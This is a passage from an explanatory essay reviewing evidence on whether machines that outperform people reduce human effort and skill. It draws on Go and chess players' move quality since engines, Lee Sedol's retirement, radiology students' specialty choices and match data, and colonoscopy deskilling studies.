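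Another experiment, by Abel and Johnson (2025) and discussed by Nikolova and colleagues, makes the evidence less clear. People read the start of a short story and could then copy out text to earn the ending. Those who thought an AI had written the story copied about 19 percent more words. But only people who chose to continue did the copying, so the two groups may already have differed by then.

In their Brookings article, Nikolova and colleagues suggest that lower motivation may partly explain why AI's large productivity gains in experiments have not yet appeared across whole economies. Their evidence is far too weak to support this, because one optional slogan at the end of a survey can't show how hard people work at their jobs, and participants never used an AI system.

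### Whether lower confidence reduces effort

A teacher writing in Ivey Business Journal's *Overcoming Feelings of Inferiority in an AI World* often hears students say "ChatGPT does this way better than me, so why should I bother?" Years ago, underachieving students told the teacher that there was always someone better than them, so AI may have given students who were already discouraged a new reason to cite. One teacher's recollection can't show whether more students now give up.

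The experiments offer only limited support for the idea that lower confidence reduces effort. The best support comes from Reich and Teeny's story experiment, in which the AI label raised both confidence and willingness to write. More confident people were also more willing, and a statistical analysis was consistent with confidence coming first. But the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so a liking for writing could have raised both. Participants who said they were willing to write also didn't have to do so. Finally, the experiment shows the effect of the label raising confidence, and we can only assume that lowering confidence would have the opposite effect.

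In other experiments, feelings and effort did not change together. The game designers lost pride but were still willing to design. People working beside a fast robot arm lost much more confidence than effort, and the students outpaced by the robot dog spent as long on the task as the others. Students who thought a computer was beating them on an intelligence test did better afterwards, unless they felt threatened. *Human vs. machine* (Spatola and Normand, 2020) found the same on a test of holding back automatic responses.

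Meaning doesn't predict effort well either. The AI label reduced the meaning of the slogan task slightly more for Americans than for the Dutch, but it barely changed how many Americans contributed. Both differences between the countries are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that people stopped contributing because the task meant less to them.

A possible explanation is that confidence and meaning affect whether people take on extra work more than they affect how hard people work at a task they already have. The slogan and the story were optional and unpaid, whereas the game designers could earn a bonus and the students with the robot dog had a set task to finish. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess. Researchers could test it by showing people a machine that outperforms them, then measuring both their effort on paid work and the time they choose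 to spend practising.

If the guess is right, a radiology trainee who loses confidence would probably still read the day's scans carefully. She would be more likely to stop studying old scans in the evenings, which no one requires but which could make her a better radiologist.

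## Go and chess players since engines became unbeatable

Professional Go players have known since 2016 that a machine plays far better than any of them. Their play barely changed at first, then improved sharply once they had engines to study with. But at least one great player stopped enjoying the game, and much of what kept the others motivated is missing from other kinds of work.

Chess players had longer than Go players to get used to machines that could beat them. The first commercial chess computer went on sale in the West in 1977 and played at best like an amateur (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023, *Training with AI*). Manufacturers were selling more than a million a year by 1981, and the machines kept improving. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. By then many amateurs had spent years playing at home against computers stronger than themselves.

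Go professionals had almost no warning that machines would overtake them. Programs could not compete with them until March 2016, when AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. DeepMind never released the program, but in 2017 other developers published engines of similar design that anyone could run, starting with a new version of Leela in February, followed by Leela Zero in October.

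Even top professional Go players have practically no chance against an engine in an ordinary game. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) puts the best humans at about 3,800 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, and recent engines far above 4,000. People have still beaten Go engines by exploiting their blind spots. The world number one, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a three-game match against the engine KataGo in July 2026, according to Lee Bok-jin's *Ten Years After Lee Sedol* (2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human victory in a series. The significance of such a victory depends on the terms, because in Go the stronger side can give the weaker one extra stones at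 the start.

### Grading seventy years of moves

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo chose its own move in each position the players had faced. The researchers then compared the player's estimated chance of winning after KataGo's move with the chance after the move the player actually made. The estimates drew on 10,000 simulated patterns of play for every decision.

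The quality score of a move, in percentage points, is

*Q* = 100 − [*w*(engine) − *w*(player)].

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 percent, the player scores 97. A player who chooses KataGo's move scores 100.

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from previous play. They found the first move that produced a sequence no professional in their records had played before, and subtracted its number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50 for novelty, and one that became new at move 15 scores 45.

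The team took each player's median score for each year and estimated how much each year differed from 1950, allowing for differences between players. Quality hardly changed for 66 years, apart from a slight rise and fall in the first ten moves during the 1980s. After 2016, it rose steeply.

The researchers had not expected such a long flat stretch, but it makes the later rise easier to attribute to engines. That would be harder in chess, because Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) found that leading players improved throughout the twentieth century.

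Novelty had been declining before 2016, because the more games are on record, the longer it takes to reach a position nobody has played, but it then rose sharply. Before the engines arrived, the move that first brought a game to a new position was about 0.6 points worse than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and the others by 0.6, which closed most of the gap.

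Shin and colleagues suggest that engines prompted players to try unfamiliar moves, and that this improved their decisions. Their data can't establish that the unfamiliar moves came first. Players may instead have become good enough to depart from traditional play without opponents taking advantage.

An engine's grade might measure how much people play like an engine rather than how well they play. Game results can't settle this, because most professional games are between two people who have both had access to engines, and if everyone improves equally, nobody wins more often. The grades are still somewhat related to winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) reports that winners' moves fell short of the engine's by 3.4 percentage points on average and losers' by 3.9, a small difference but one based on almost a million moves.

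### Memorised moves or better judgement

Players could have raised their scores by memorising engines' opening moves without understanding them. In the first of several tests of this, Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves also improved after 2016. This rules out copying KataGo's first choice as the only explanation, but players may have memorised its second choice or another engine's first choice.

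By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game in the records contains, so a player can't simply replay a whole game from memory. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose. It also rose for moves that players made immediately after their opponent departed from the engine's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

These tests are good evidence that players aren't memorising whole games, but players can also memorise parts of a game. Go professionals learn standard sequences for playing in the corners of the board, much as chess players learn openings, so a position can be new as a whole even when every corner is familiar.

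In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that players adopted a common set of corner sequences. The researchers defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and tracked these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most popular pattern of the engine era had almost never appeared before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7 percent. The combined share of the four most common patterns stayed between 8 and 13 percent for about 15 years, then rose to as much as 37 percent.

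Go play became both more novel and less diverse. Professionals abandoned old sequences, and many adopted the same few new ones, which a player can follow without knowing why they work.

The improvement also faded as games went on. Shin, Kim and Kim found it only in the first 50 moves, with no clear change between moves 51 and 140. Choi and colleagues compared players under 27, whom they expected to have used engines more, with older players. The younger group's extra improvement averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. Since each player makes half the moves, that adds up to about 3 points over the first 30 moves and 4.5 over the first 180. So about two thirds of the extra improvement came in the first 30 moves, where preparation helps most.

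Professionals spent less time on the standard patterns, which they had studied beforehand, and more on the later stages, where preparation runs out. They seem to have moved their effort to the part of the game they still had to work out for themselves, rather than thinking less. This is fairly encouraging, since they knew a machine could have found every move.

Professionals' play also shows signs of deeper change. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how many parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. They repeated this many times and combined the links into a single number, which is high when one move can affect several unsettled fights and low when each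 part of the board can be judged separately.

By this measure, the entanglement of professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019 before settling above its earlier level. Players now leave more of the board unresolved, as engines do, but they handle the resulting positions less well. In even positions, people's mistakes become more frequent through the late middle game, while engines' error rates appear to stay low.

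The early start of the rise is hard to explain by AlphaGo alone. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in moves after a new version of Crazy Stone came out in 2015. Something else may have started the change in style, and strong engines may then have sped it up.

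People can also use an engine to learn ideas that no human has taught them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters became better at solving them. This small study shows that such learning is possible, but not how often it happens when a player studies alone with an engine.

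### Knowing that AlphaGo was better

For most of the 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, professionals knew that a machine was better but had no strong engine of their own. They could study the games DeepMind published, but these contained only the moves. This period is the closest Go has come to a test of how knowing that a machine is better affects players, separate from the effects of having one to train with.

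Shin, Kim and Kim examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020. The gap between the players' moves and the engine's best moves barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory, then narrowed markedly after October 2017. Learning that a machine was superior therefore neither worsened the professionals' play nor improved it much.

The three researchers think that players improved because the new engines showed the analysis behind their moves. A professional could enter any position and see the moves the engine was evaluating, the likely replies, and how much each move would change the chance of winning, although the engine didn't explain why a move was good. Players may also have improved because they could practise against these engines as much as they liked, or because they had had more time to learn. The study can't separate these explanations.

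Choi and colleagues date the change from Leela's release in February 2017, which conflicts with this less than it seems to. They estimate that the improvement was only about 0.2 percentage points per move in the first quarter after the release, then grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. Such a slow start would be easy to miss before October.

Professionals may have been improving for reasons unrelated to engines. Both teams compared each player's results with that player's earlier ones, so the arrival of stronger newcomers can't explain the rise. As a further check, Shin, Kim and Kim looked at South Korean players who were doing compulsory military service when engines became available and had no access to them for at least six months. Conscripts can play in at most about one tournament a month, and they lack the time and fast computers needed to study with an engine.

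The conscripts did not clearly improve. After open-source engines arrived, the other players narrowed their gap to the engine by 0.28 percentage points more than the conscripts did, with a standard error of 0.09. In the months before that, when players had only AlphaGo's example, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from zero.

Military service might have held the conscripts back in any case, because they were playing and practising less. Players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, did not detectably fall behind, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Professionals improved more in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, than in Japan, where it was low.

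None of these results measures effort directly. Professionals may have kept up the quality of their play by working harder, or enjoyed the game less while playing it just as well. The 19 months were also too short to show whether discouraged players would eventually study less.

### Who learned most

Choi and colleagues graded 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in almost 25,000 games between 2015 and 2019. Before February 2017, the average move among the first 30 of a game reduced the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards, this loss was 0.76 points smaller, or about 30 percent. Over each player's 15 moves in that part of the game, the improvement adds up to about 11 points, although the opponent had usually improved too. Players also made a third fewer errors that cut their chance of winning by at least 10 points.

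Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move more than older players. Their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1 to 58.5 percent. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues put the increase at 2.4 percentage points. The higher win rate is further evidence that the younger players improved and were not just choosing moves more like the engine's.

Choi and colleagues think that younger players were more open to engines and better able to use them. Younger players also have a stronger incentive to study with engines, because they have more years left in their careers to use what they learn. The researchers had no record of who used an engine or for how long, so they could not tell whether younger players studied more or learned more from each hour.

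The evidence on skill is less clear. Players at all levels improved, and the weakest professionals improved slightly more. Their loss per move fell by up to 49 percent, compared with up to 45 percent for the top tenth of players. Lee Sedol, however, argued in a lecture that AI had widened the gap in ability because the top players make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match*).

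Both could be right, because the statistics cover openings up to 2019, and a weak professional can close much of the gap in openings by learning a few good sequences. A top player may gain more from understanding what to do next. In the later study by Choi and colleagues, the strongest players adopted the new patterns most heavily. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 percent of the patterns that the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6 percent for the bottom tenth.

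In chess, learning depended on having a machine that played better than oneself. Gaessler and Piezunka compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, who could not until about 1989. Their data run from 1970 to 2000 and, according to a Max Planck Institute summary, cover over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Western players pulled ahead in 1977 and lost that advantage after 1989, as would be expected if the computers helped.

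Access to the machines raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points on average. That increases the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent. The effect is small partly because the average covers everyone in the region, including players who never bought a computer.

Only players weaker than the best chess computer on sale clearly benefited from access to one. The machine was worth practising with because it was better than they were. They also gained more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. But players with access to computers were worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, perhaps because the computers they practised against rarely made any.

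### Whether people kept playing

These studies measure the quality of moves by people who still play, so they miss anyone who gave up Go in 2017 or never took it up because a computer had spoiled its appeal. To find out how common such cases are, researchers would need to track the number of new professionals, association members and active amateurs in Korea, Japan and China. The data would need to start well before 2016, because AlphaGo could not have caused a decline that began in the 1990s.

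Professional Go did not collapse after engines became unbeatable. The database that Choi and colleagues used for both their studies contains about 5,000 games a year from 2015 to 2019, compared with an average of about 3,700 a year from 2003 to 2021. These figures rule out little more than a sudden collapse, because better record-keeping could explain the difference and two of the five busier years came before players had strong engines. Top players could also still win large prizes. In 2020, four years after AlphaGo's victory, Shin Jin-seo won about $920,000 and a leading Japanese player won about $1.18 million.

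Counts of chess players can be misleading. *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* notes that FIDE, the international chess federation, lowered the minimum rating for its list from 2200 to 1500. That would have lengthened the list even if nobody new had taken up chess. The number of online accounts is also unreliable, because people can open several and abandon them all. Some accounts also belong to people who let an engine choose their moves. In 2020, Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for this kind of cheating.

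Gaessler and Piezunka provide firmer evidence about tournament participation. They found that chess players with access to computers entered fewer tournaments. The same group's results improved, which makes widespread discouragement an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that players had entered some tournaments mainly for practice and could now practise at home. The data on access show only where computers were on sale, so some players may have lost interest while others trained harder.

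### Why Lee Sedol retired

Lee Sedol's first response to AlphaGo, in 2016, was to say that it "made me realize that I must study Go more". Gizmodo reported that he had also spoken of feeling "powerless" during the match. In 2019 he ended his 25-year career, explaining that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated", in the translation VICE published.

In a 2024 interview that The Star republished as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns*, Lee Sedol said, "I could no longer enjoy the game. So I retired." He had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's personality. He told Asia Economy that learning Go after AI felt "like looking at an answer sheet". He said he might still learn Go if he were born again, but was no longer sure he would become a professional.

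Lee retired because being the best meant less to him, and he took less pleasure in finding moves once anyone could look them up. Losing tournaments was not his concern, since he would have faced only people in them, and he did not mention money. His case shows that knowing a machine is superior can end a player's career even when the machine does not compete for his prizes or replace him.

AlphaGo may not have been Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. He retired more than three years after their match, and on Korean television in 2020 he said only that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, as Kim reported in *Lee Sedol*. Much of what he has said about the decision also comes from interviews given years later, in which AlphaGo was bound to be the main subject.

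Lee, now a professor at the Korean university UNIST, has recently been more hopeful. *"I Too Lost My Job to AI... No Need to Panic"* (Yeon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he described himself as another person who had lost his job to AI and told people not to panic. The following month, *AI's Advance Since AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026) reported his view that the difference in ability between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like that between heaven and earth. Lee, who had left Go because of the machines, took the players who stayed as proof that people improve quickly when they understand AI and learn from it.

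Those players describe both gains and losses. Shin Jin-seo has said that training with an engine gives him "limitless help". He also said that going over games with other players, once a normal part of a professional's study, had become "almost meaningless". Lee's older brother, Lee Sang-hoon, who still plays professionally and trains with AI, said that professionals were trying to close the gap with the engines but remained "a long way away".

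Fan Hui, the European champion, lost to AlphaGo in private a few months before Lee did. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, he said the games made him see Go completely differently, and his world ranking rose sharply. Fan and Lee are exceptional people whom journalists had reason to interview. A mid-ranked professional who quietly stopped studying would be less likely to make the news.

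### Why games may be a favourable case

Tournaments ban engines, so players still need the skill to find every move themselves during a game. In most jobs, though, an employer has no reason to exclude a machine that does the work better. A translator whose client accepts machine output may have nothing to do but correct it, and a student can have a machine write an essay unless the teacher prevents it.

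Some chess tournaments let players consult an engine, and others are contests between engines. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same players did in these events and in conventional ones. It concluded that adopting AI made people's traditional competitive abilities obsolete, although it also complemented people in other ways. Once everyone had an engine, strong players could not count on the advantage that years of study gave them in conventional tournaments.

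The ban also takes work to enforce. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an engine in an online match against a top player, during a tournament with $175,000 in prizes. Her moves were on average about 1.0 percentage point worse than the engine's, compared with 2.4 points in her other games. Suspicion spread on online forums, and she confessed two months later. If such cheating were easy and safe, honest players would have much less reason to study.

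Go and chess players compete against other humans, so they don't lose prizes to engines. If anything, engines make studying more urgent, since a player who ignores them will fall behind rivals who use them. A freelance translator who loses customers to a program is more like the people who competed with the robot arm, because the translator's rival is a machine.

Feedback in Go is fast and exact. A player can enter a move, see within seconds how it changes the chance of winning, and then try another. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, points out that successful learning normally requires immediate feedback. Players improved after October 2017, when engines that gave such feedback became widely available, which suggests how much it matters. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait months for a biopsy or a later scan to reveal a missed tumour, and may never hear about it. A program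 can mark a suspected tumour at once, but the mark may be wrong. In translation and essay writing, a machine may have no single best answer to show.

Audiences pay to watch people play. Each of the leading Go countries hosts more than ten major corporate-sponsored tournaments a year, even though two engines could produce better games at almost no cost. Spectators care about who wins, how the players cope with pressure and whether a favourite can recover from a mistake. Other performers, such as musicians and athletes, may benefit from the same preference for people. Patients who want an accurate reading of a scan have much less reason to prefer a human, and may prefer a machine if it is more accurate.

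The people in these studies are unusual too. Professional Go players have devoted much of their lives to one game, and they had already accepted that most of them would never be the best. Someone who chose an occupation for its salary may have less reason to keep improving after a machine overtakes them. Students are even less committed, because they can still choose a different field.

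## Radiology students and trainees who expect machines to surpass them

A forecast that machines will outperform radiologists could deter medical students long before it comes true, because they can still choose another specialty. Professional Go players, by contrast, had already spent years mastering the game when engines overtook them. In surveys, many students say AI has made radiology less attractive, but almost all training posts still fill. There is very little direct evidence on whether radiology trainees put in less effort.

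### How a forecast can deter people

Doctors who completed UK radiology training between 2021 and 2025 took 5.8 years on average, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. This training comes after medical school, so a student who chooses radiology today has to guess what hospitals will pay for in the late 2030s and beyond.

Suppose training takes six years and costs a doctor £200,000 in lost earnings, fees and hard work, compared with starting another job straight away. It then adds £30,000 a year to the doctor's pay for 30 years. In each year there is a chance *h* that machines take away the value of the skill and the extra pay ends for good. Ignoring interest, a new trainee's expected gain is

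30,000 × [(1 − *h*)⁷ + (1 − *h*)⁸ + … + (1 − *h*)³⁶] − 200,000.

| Yearly chance that the extra pay ends | Chance that it outlasts training | Years of extra pay a new trainee can expect | Expected gain for a new trainee | Expected gain for a doctor about to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30 | £700,000 | £900,000 |
| 2% | 89% | 19.7 | £392,000 | £668,000 |
| 5% | 74% | 11.0 | £129,000 | £448,000 |
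| 10% | 53% | 4.6 | −£63,000 | £259,000 |

Training stops being worthwhile for a new trainee when the yearly chance reaches just under 8 percent. A doctor about to qualify has already paid for the training, so they should finish even at 10 percent. The same forecast could therefore stop a student from applying but hardly affect a senior trainee. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real trainees could switch specialty when the extra pay ended and save part of the cost.

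The value of training depends on whether hospitals will keep paying for the skill, which they may do even if a machine is better at it. A student might see a 10 percent chance each year that machines overtake radiologists, but only an even chance that pay then falls. The yearly chance of machines reducing pay is then 5 percent, and training is still worthwhile.

A forecast like this also makes studying hard during training less worthwhile. At 10 percent a year, a new trainee can expect to use what she learns for 4.6 years instead of 30, so an extra evening studying old scans loses about 85 percent of its lifetime value. But some of the benefit comes much sooner, because studying helps her pass exams and treat patients.

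### What students said from 2018 to 2026

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. In March 2018, Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues surveyed students at Canada's 17 medical schools and received more than 300 responses. Over 29 percent expected AI to replace radiologists and 67 percent expected it to reduce demand for them, according to Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology*. AuntMinnie's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports that one in six students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI.

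In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (2020), Cherry Sit and colleagues report that about half of 484 students were less likely to consider radiology because of advances in AI. Some of these students may never have been going to choose radiology, so the result doesn't mean that half of all future radiologists would choose another specialty.

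AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* reports that students who had been taught about AI were more likely to consider specializing in radiology. The teaching may have reassured them, or students who already liked radiology may have sought out the teaching.

Between February and April 2020, Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee surveyed 463 students at 32 US medical schools. They asked about a more definite decision, whether to rank radiology first. Because of AI, one in six students who would otherwise have ranked it first did not, according to AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*. This matched the Canadian result. About half of those who still had radiology among their top three choices were worried about AI.

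Students give milder answers when they can express uncertainty. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2023), 27 of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty, 95 said it might, and 159 said it would not. AuntMinnie's *Medical students concerned about AI's impact on radiology* describes a review of 21 studies available by March 2023, in which 22.4 percent of respondents were less likely to choose radiology because of AI.

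The review also found that students were more worried than residents, the doctors already in specialty training. This fits the example above, in which a forecast matters less to people who have already completed much of their training. But residents have also already chosen their specialty, and the students most worried about AI may have chosen a different one.

A 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents found both fear and enthusiasm about AI. Of those interested in radiology, 33 percent said AI discouraged them, 13 percent said it encouraged them and 33 percent said it had no influence, according to a summary by the technology vendor RT Medical. The discouraged respondents were still interested in radiology, and these figures exclude anyone who had lost interest completely because of AI.

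According to the summary, AI had influenced the thinking of 91 percent of those interested in radiology, which is hard to reconcile with a third reporting no influence. Perhaps some had thought about AI a great deal without being swayed either way. Only 13 percent of the whole sample, about 52 people, ranked radiology first, so the percentages for those interested may be based on few answers.

People who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were 50 percent less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that this belief alone can change people's career choices. But lack of interest could also lead to the belief, because people with no interest in radiology may know less about the work and find it easier to imagine a machine doing it.

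### Whether students stayed away

Most of the US students surveyed in early 2020 applied for residency over the next three years. Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and a computer assigns the places each March in a process called the Match. Diagnostic radiology had 17 unfilled places in 2021, one in 2022 and none in 2023, according to the APDR, the association of US radiology program directors. Radiology was becoming harder to get into while the students who had told researchers about their fears were applying.

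Longer-term trends also show little sign of a general move away from radiology. In *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* (2026), Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found that the number of applicants rose by 9.4 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the number of places rose by 11.3 percent. Competition for places had increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, around the time of Hinton's warning.

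The most recent APDR figures show 15.5 percent fewer radiology applicants for the 2026 Match than at the peak in 2023. The number of applicants to all specialties was 6 percent below its 2025 peak. Among MD graduates of US medical schools, the fall from the peak was 18.9 percent in radiology and 9.8 percent across all specialties, so radiology in particular may have become less attractive.

AI is a plausible cause, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT appeared. But during these years US programs also began letting applicants send a limited number of signals to the programs they most want, which may have discouraged people who applied to radiology only as a fallback. The application figures can't separate the two explanations.

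The fall in applicants has had little effect on recruitment so far. Diagnostic radiology programs filled 1,238 of 1,268 places in 2026, according to totals added up from the results AuntMinnie (2026) lists for each type of place. They had filled 1,216 in 2025 and 1,176 in 2023, when there were fewer places. The 30 vacancies were the most since 2020, when there were 35. Radiology still filled 97.6 percent of its places, while the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP, 2026) reports a rate of just over 93 percent across all specialties.

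In the UK, at least 99 percent of first-year radiology posts have been filled every year since 2013, and applications per post have risen from about 4 to 11. These ratios exaggerate radiology's popularity, because doctors can apply to several specialties at once. *'Grim' career prospects*, an article on the 2025 figures, lists about 11 applications per post in radiology, compared with 13 in anaesthetics and 14 in emergency medicine.

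A rise in total applications could also hide a loss of interest among UK students. In 2026 a new law gave UK graduates and some other doctors priority for training posts. According to NHS England's *Impact of Medical Training Prioritisation Act on specialty training recruitment* (2026), doctors without priority received 1.75 percent of accepted first-round offers, down from 27.95 percent the year before. These figures cover all specialties, but they show that a large supply of other doctors could have filled any places that discouraged UK students did not take.

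Filled training posts don't prove that AI put nobody off. With 11 applications for each post, every post would probably still fill if half the applicants disappeared, but some would go to different people. If AI drove away the students who cared most about finding what others miss, hospitals could fill every post and still end up with less motivated trainees.

Students who followed Hinton's advice would have avoided a profession that is short of people. The Royal College of Radiologists estimates that the UK needs another 2,313 full-time consultants, a shortfall of 32 percent. Yet a lack of money led 38 percent of departments to freeze hiring in 2025, twice the share in 2024. Students therefore have reasons besides AI to worry about finding a job as a radiologist.

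### Whether radiologists work beside a better machine

AI systems now mark possible abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some draft an interpretation. Three quarters of UK radiology departments use AI, and 58 percent use it to highlight features on scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Nearly three quarters of the departments that use it to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had no effect on their workload.

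A large Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), had more impressive results. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and most scans were read by only one radiologist.

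Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening, without more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44 percent fewer readings with AI.

Radiologists read the scans in both groups, so the trial didn't test whether the software would do better alone. Its results show that screening can improve when radiologists do far less of the reading, which may worry a student choosing a career more than a program narrowly beating a radiologist would.

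Even if the time spent reading and reporting scans fell by 44 percent throughout radiology, the UK would still have too few radiologists. Consultants spend about 48 percent of their time on this work, so the cut would save about 21 percent of their time, which is less than the present shortfall of 32 percent. The saving would probably be smaller for complex scans than for mammograms, most of which are normal. Demand is also still growing. In England the number of complex scans rose by 9 percent in the latest year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3 percent.

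Most radiologists don't work beside a machine that does their whole job better, though many use software that may beat them at particular tasks. Trainees still mostly expect a superior machine rather than work with one. Radiology is therefore well suited to studying how people respond when they expect to be overtaken, but not to studying what happens afterwards.

### Skill after working with AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the clearest evidence on how doctors perform without AI after working with it. During the procedure, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and draws a box around possible polyps. As in radiology, the main danger is missing something visible.

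*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

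A fall of about a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign AI at random, and the patients examined without it may have changed once the software was available. For example, doctors might have saved the software for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed.

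In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

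The inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9 percent of patients before they had AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after losing it. The apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' rates barely changed across the same three phases, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

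Some doctors contributed so few colonoscopies that these results don't rule out moderate gains or losses. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, because older people are more likely to have polyps. Doctors early in their careers would also be expected to improve with practice, and the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so normal learning could have hidden some harm from AI.

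To explain why the Polish doctors got worse when the Norwegians did not, Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any decline may therefore be temporary. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because an ability that returns when the software is removed was probably never lost. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software's box to appear and looked less carefully without it.

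An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Pedersen's team cites, gives this idea some support. Doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on, which suggests they searched less of the image themselves. But the Polish and Norwegian studies also defined a find differently, and nobody has tested whether the Polish doctors recovered.

For trainees, never acquiring a skill may be a bigger risk than losing one. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) examined the later independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those trained conventionally. With so few doctors and no random assignment, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result, but it is evidence against the idea that learning with AI necessarily leaves people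 helpless without it.

The benefits of AI may also depend on how good a doctor already is. Pedersen's team describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' ability to detect adenomas without AI did not decline after it was introduced. Those who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not. Lee Sedol similarly claimed that the best Go players make better use of AI.

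Losing some skills may do no harm. Wu notes that CT and MRI made some of the skills needed for reading ordinary X-rays less important, because radiologists had better images to read. But CT and MRI gave radiologists more to interpret, while AI does part of the interpreting. Trainees still need that skill to catch AI's mistakes.

### What is known about trainees' effort

None of these colonoscopy studies set out to measure effort. A doctor may find fewer polyps because she is less skilled, is less careful or has different patients. The best clue to effort is how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. In the Norwegian study, both groups took longer with AI than without it. They may have searched harder, or they may have spent the extra time checking the software's false alarms. The times are also missing for many patients who had polyps removed.

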